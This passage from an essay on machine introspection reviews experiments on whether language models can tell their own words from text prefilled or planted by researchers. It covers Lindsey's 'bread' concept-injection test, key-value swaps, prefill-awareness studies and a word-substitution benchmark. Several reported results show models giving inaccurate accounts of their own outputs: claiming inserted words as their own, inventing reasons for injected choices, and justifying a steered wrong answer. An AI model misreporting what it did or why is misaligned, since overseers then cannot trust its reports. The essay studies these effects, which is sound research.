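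Boppana and colleagues needed a probe that combined activations from many tokens, because single-token probes did little better than chance. An answer that a model has settled on but not yet written may therefore be spread across the stored results of earlier positions, so a search at one position could miss it.

On an easy question, a model's internal state often favours the answer before the chain of thought begins. That state can also shape the reasoning. When researchers pushed one small model's activations towards "yes" on a question about sport, the model justified its wrong answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In the tool-use experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues, steering changed both the decision and the length of the reasoning.

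The preference for an answer may also settle partway through. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked a small Qwen3 model whether the sum of four numbers was even, and required a five-line reply with the verdict at the end. At each token they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two verdicts:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They counted the model as committed once δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2, a probability of about 88 per cent, and did not switch sides again. On average, the model committed 17 tokens before the verdict, which came at about the 43rd token. When the task was to say which of two sums was larger, it committed almost at the start, 31 tokens before a verdict at about the 37th.

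This is a weaker kind of commitment than Bratman's. A preference may have stayed the same only because nothing came up that would change it, and once a model has written down an even total, "yes" is the only verdict consistent with that total. Zhang and colleagues also found that steering could shift δ without reliably changing the verdict the model then wrote.

When a model works out its answer only during the reasoning, the first words of the chain of thought can't express that answer. They may express something more limited, such as what to try first, as in "Let me add the numbers." No written message comes before those words. If they needed one, that message would need another before it, and so on, which is Ryle's regress.

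## Whether a model can tell its own words from words put in its mouth

People can usually say whether they meant a word. If a guide tells a tourist that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and the tourist asks whether she meant to say "Barcelona", she doesn't have to work out which city she was likely to name. Anscombe held that people know such things without observing themselves. A language model will also answer the question, but it could do so just by rereading the conversation and judging that "Barcelona" looks wrong, as anyone else could. Its answer would be better evidence of an intention if it depended on something the model had computed before the word appeared.

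### A word that does not fit

A prefill is text that researchers write into a model's turn as if the model had produced it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefills with a range of Claude models. Lindsey asked each model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as the answer. In the next user turn, Lindsey asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied that it was an accident.

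Lindsey then planted a trace of "bread" in the activations from before the answer. To find a suitable pattern, Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − μ(other words)

Lindsey added this pattern, at various strengths, to the activations at every token of the sentence about the painting. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to say it had meant the word. It also made up reasons why bread had come to mind. In one case the reason was so odd that the model took back its claim.

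Lindsey measured the effect on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had another Claude model judge whether each reply disowned the word. Replies that claimed the word and then backed away from it did not count as disowning it, so the measure somewhat overstates how firmly the model accepted the words. As a control, Lindsey also injected the pattern for an unrelated word, in case any disturbance would make the model agree that it had meant what it said. Injecting the pattern for the matching word reduced denials more than this control did.

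The timing of the injection also mattered. When Lindsey injected "bread" on the follow-up question instead of the sentence, the model was not as willing to accept the word. So having bread "in mind" when it answered was not enough.

The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and smaller in many of the others. Lindsey warns that the test used a single wording, that models never encounter injected patterns in training, and that the pattern for "bread" may carry other meanings too. The models also differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show why some did better.

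### How a model can look back

Changing the activations at one layer also changes the keys and values that later layers compute at the same token, and these remain cached when the model processes the follow-up question.

Lindsey suggests that attention might also make the comparison. At the filled-in word, the model would compute a query that stands for the word that appeared, and an earlier key would stand for the word it had been about to write. Attention scores a match by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results:

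match = q · k

Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for "bread" and one for "frame". If the model was about to write "frame", the key is (0, 1). The filled-in word, "bread", gives the query (1, 0), so the match is 0. Injecting "bread" with a strength of 2 changes the key to (2, 1) and raises the match to 2. Lindsey offers this kind of mechanism as a plausible guess but did not trace it in the model.

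In another experiment, Lindsey again injected a word's pattern into the models' processing of a sentence, but asked them which word came to mind. The models named the injected word far more often than chance, and could still copy out the sentence when asked. The injection can therefore change what a model would have said, as well as its record of what it would have said. If the altered model really would have written "bread", its claim to have meant the word is less mistaken than it seems.

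But in Opus 4.1 that experiment worked best with injections about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and injections there did not make the model accept a filled-in word. Injections just past halfway worked best for that. Perhaps the model uses its middle layers to compare the word with its earlier state, so a later injection comes too late to affect the comparison. If so, the comparison uses something from an earlier stage of processing than the state that finally selects the word, and this is less obviously an intention to say "bread".

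### Whether the word only seems to fit

A model could disown "bread" without consulting any earlier plan, by working out afresh which words suit a sentence about a painting and finding that "bread" isn't one of them. Lindsey's injection shows that whether the model disowns the word depends partly on stored activations, but those activations also carry the model's reading of the sentence. Injecting "bread" might make the sentence about the painting look more like another of Lindsey's 50 sentences, "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", after which "bread" would be a natural answer.

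Lindsey tried to guard against this by checking whether the model could still copy the sentence. That check would detect whether the injection had overwritten the words, but not whether it had changed what the sentence seemed to be about. A person can repeat a sentence exactly even if someone has misled her about its subject. The control with the later injection doesn't exclude this explanation either, since a pattern injected during the follow-up question would not affect the model's stored reading of the sentence.

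A post on the blog kindgracekind raises the related worry that the injected states may affect what the model later reports about its behaviour without having affected the behaviour. This is certainly true of the filled-in word, because the experimenter chose it. But that doesn't settle whether the model uses the same kind of state when nobody has interfered.

Follow-up studies have mostly used another task in Lindsey's paper, in which the model is told that researchers may inject a "thought" and has to say whether they have. Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected word in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings, and never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. Results from other studies vary. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no successes in 400 trials. *Introspection or entropy?*, another LessWrong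 post, examines whether an injection just makes open models more likely to say "yes" to any question, and argues that these models are not really reading their own states.

That explanation works less well for the "bread" test. If an injection only pushed the model towards agreeing, an unrelated word should have worked as well as the matching one. Lederman and Mahowald report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can notice something unusual without reliably identifying the injected concept. But a model that detected only a disturbance would have no reason to accept "bread" after a "bread" injection and not after an unrelated one. Recognising that a word matches an earlier state is presumably easier than naming that state with nothing to compare it to.

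In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the stored keys and values of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, stopped steering it, and only then asked whether it had detected an injection. The model almost always said no. When the researchers first explained how it might detect one, the rate of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent when there was no injection. When they replaced the explanation with a poetic text, injections made "yes" less likely. So stored activations can affect a later report even though nothing in the text reveals them, but whether they do depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

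The philosophical question is what the model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes representing one's own state from detecting an irregularity and reporting it. A smoke alarm does only the second. When Claude says that "bread" was an accident, it may have represented that it was going to say something else, or it may only have registered a poor match and described it in the words people use for slips. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly demonstrate that Claude represents its own state.

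### Changing the request after the answer

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the "bread" test, but it uses whole topics and an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B. It pairs open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis". In 50 runs of each open-ended request, the chat-trained model's topics varied much less than those of the same model before chat training. The chat-trained model came closer than the models in the number games to making one consistent choice without writing it down.

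G. and Lindsey told the model that there was a 50 per cent chance that someone else had written the opening words of its answer, and asked it to say whether this had happened after completing the answer. They then gave it the open request about food and began its answer with "Haggis is". In five of the eight topics, short openings like this reliably led the model to say that its answer had been prefilled, with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

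They then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from the request about haggis. The probability that the model would call its answer prefilled fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in the stored keys and values for a different topic could make it wrongly say that someone else had begun its answer. This happened in all eight subjects for at least one timing of the swap.

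The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it between the model's answer and its assessment of that answer. They left the activations for the answer unchanged, so the verdict must have changed because of information the model retrieved from the request during the assessment.

They also tested whether the verdict depended on how unexpected the opening words were. The model has activation patterns that track this for each incoming token, and changing those patterns makes its next prediction more or less certain. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap that lay along these patterns, the verdict didn't change. Applying the rest of the swap reproduced the full effect. This is good evidence against one version of the likelihood explanation, in which the verdict depends only on a stored record of how unexpected the opening words were.

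The swap experiment is weaker evidence for a stored intention. G. and Lindsey describe the activations at the request as holding the model's intended topic, but they also hold the request itself. After the swap, those activations represent a request to describe haggis, so an answer about haggis fits better than one about pizza, whether or not the model ever settled on a food. The original detection has a similar explanation, because "Haggis is" is an abrupt reply to someone who has asked you to think of a food. A better test would use two open requests that lead the model to different foods, and swap the activations between them.

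The model's explanations of its verdicts don't establish whether it can tell its own words from prefilled ones. In one sample transcript, it judged an answer about the colour blue to be prefilled and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The swaps show that such verdicts can depend on the stored request, which this explanation doesn't mention.

### What models go by

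In more ordinary conversations, models seem to rely on many clues that an outsider could also use. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as independent and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted reasoning or an answer that favoured the other option, and asked the model whether anyone had tampered with its words. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own words. With stronger prompting, it detected up to 95 per cent of inserted reasoning.

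Anthropic's models disowned inserted reasoning much more often when another model had reworded it, but they were not consistently more likely to go back to their usual preference. When an inserted preference conflicted with their own, the main effect was that they went back to their own. Opus 4.5 did so after nearly half of the insertions into its reasoning, and in about half of those cases it still said that the inserted words were its own.

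Some of the clues the models used had little to do with authorship. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work that had succeeded than work that had failed. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake, and removing the tags changed its verdicts. A person who denies having written a letter because the handwriting is wrong may be right, but she is reasoning from evidence, like Anscombe's detective, rather than from her own intention, like the shopper with the list.

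Models rarely object to a substituted word unless someone asks. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 open models answer simple factual questions and replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "rowboat". For every model, the next few words were on average less predictable after a replacement, though this may mean only that nonsense is hard to continue. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and fewer than one in a thousand said that somebody had substituted a word.

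Some models took responsibility for the inserted words. One Qwen model had chosen "the" but found "Rowboat" at the end of its answer about the days of the week. It apologised and explained that it had meant to say "That's all!" A Gemma model, which had also chosen "the", claimed that it had written "scarf" to be playful.

### Beside the voice exchange

Cetoli's models behaved much like some of the speakers at Lund University who said "grey" and heard themselves say "green". Some of those speakers answered with the word they had heard, and others corrected it with "I mean grey". In both experiments, the speaker chose one word, was given another, and explained the difference as its own mistake. The "bread" test differs because the model never got to choose a word.

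| | Voice exchange | Replacing "the" | "Bread" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word the speaker chose | "Grey" | "The" | None |
| Word that took its place | "Green", a likely mistake | An unrelated word | An unrelated word |
| What the experimenter asked | "What did you say?" | Nothing about the word | Whether the model meant the word |
| Usual response | Speakers accepted about half of the exchanges | Incoherent text, with hardly any mention of a replacement | The model disowned the word |
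| Change to states from before the word | None | None | A matching pattern, which made the model more willing to accept the word |

Claude usually disowned "bread", but that doesn't show it knows its own intentions better than people do. The Lund team chose a substitute that their speakers were already half prepared to say. "Bread" after a sentence about a painting is more like hearing the syllable "ah" in a stranger's voice after saying "bi", and few people accepted that as their own speech. When Wang and colleagues inserted fluent arguments instead of a stray word, Opus 4.5 accepted most of them. People and models both seem to accept a substitute more readily when it is plausible.

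The questions were different too. Lund speakers were asked what they had said, and a speaker who answered "green" was wrong. The model was right about which word appeared in its turn, and was asked whether it had meant that word.

*Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2015) calls the view that speakers check their words against a clear intention a "comparator" model, and the rival view "inferential". Lindsey's explanation of the "bread" result combines the two, with the model comparing the word with an earlier state and then using the match to infer whether it meant the word. The human study couldn't test this combination because the experimenters changed only what people heard and had no way to plant an intention to say "green".

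### An intention, a record or an inference

Accepting "bread" doesn't show that the model said the word intentionally, because Lindsey chose it. Davidson's climber had a desire and belief with the right content, but they caused his action in the wrong way. The injected pattern has the right content, or something close to it, but didn't cause the word at all. Even if the altered model would have said "bread" by itself, it didn't, just as a guest who is about to ask for bread hasn't asked for it if someone else asks first in her voice.

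When the model accepts a word as its own, it is therefore making an inference, but it may base that inference on a record. The ordinary case, in which the model disowns a word and nobody has altered its activations, is more revealing. If Lindsey is right, the model disowns the word partly because its stored activations contain what it had been about to write. On the rival reading, they contain only what the sentence was about. The experiments show that stored activations affect whether the model accepts or disowns a word, but they don't show which reading is correct.

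Models also give reasons for their choices afterward, whether or not they have a record of any. When Shkolnikov used a random draw to make a model's choice, the model later justified whichever option was drawn. When the text already contained both a choice and a reason, the model repeated that reason. Claude's explanation of why bread came to mind is therefore no evidence that it happened that way.

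A record of what the model was about to write might only record a prediction. Lindsey calls such predictions "intentions" when they concern the assistant's words, because the program draws those words from them. But a network can also predict what the user will write, and we wouldn't say that it intends the user's words. If a word doesn't match an intention, the word counts as the mistake. A model fits this description when it calls "bread" an accident, or when it returns to a preference after someone has inserted the opposite one.

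Most of these corrections have another explanation, however. After Cetoli's program had replaced "the" in an answer about Australia, one Gemma model wrote "Canoeberra" and then "Wait, I mean Canberra." It could have made that correction because it knows the capital of Australia. Similarly, a preference that survives seven rewordings of a question is still available after the insertion, so the model could use it to make a correction. It would be stronger evidence if a model rejected a suitable word only because it had been about to write a different one. The "haggis" case comes closest, but that model had been told to look for tampering.

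It might help to ask something more exact than whether a model meant a word. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) proposes asking what probability the model gave to the word that came next, or which other word it had rated most likely. Researchers can check the answers against the model's computations. Geiping trained models to report several kinds of information about their processing, and they learned to do so without losing other abilities. However, Geiping's criteria don't specify how the information reaches the report, so a trained model might reconstruct its earlier prediction instead of retrieving it. Training may also create an ability that the model did not have before.

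All of these tests concern a word, a topic or a preference. Lindsey suggests injecting whole propositions too. Researchers could fill in the answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and inject either that claim or its denial into the earlier activations. Both involve Madrid, Spain and capitals, so if the model accepted the sentence as its own only when researchers injected the claim, it would be comparing its words with something much closer to a message.
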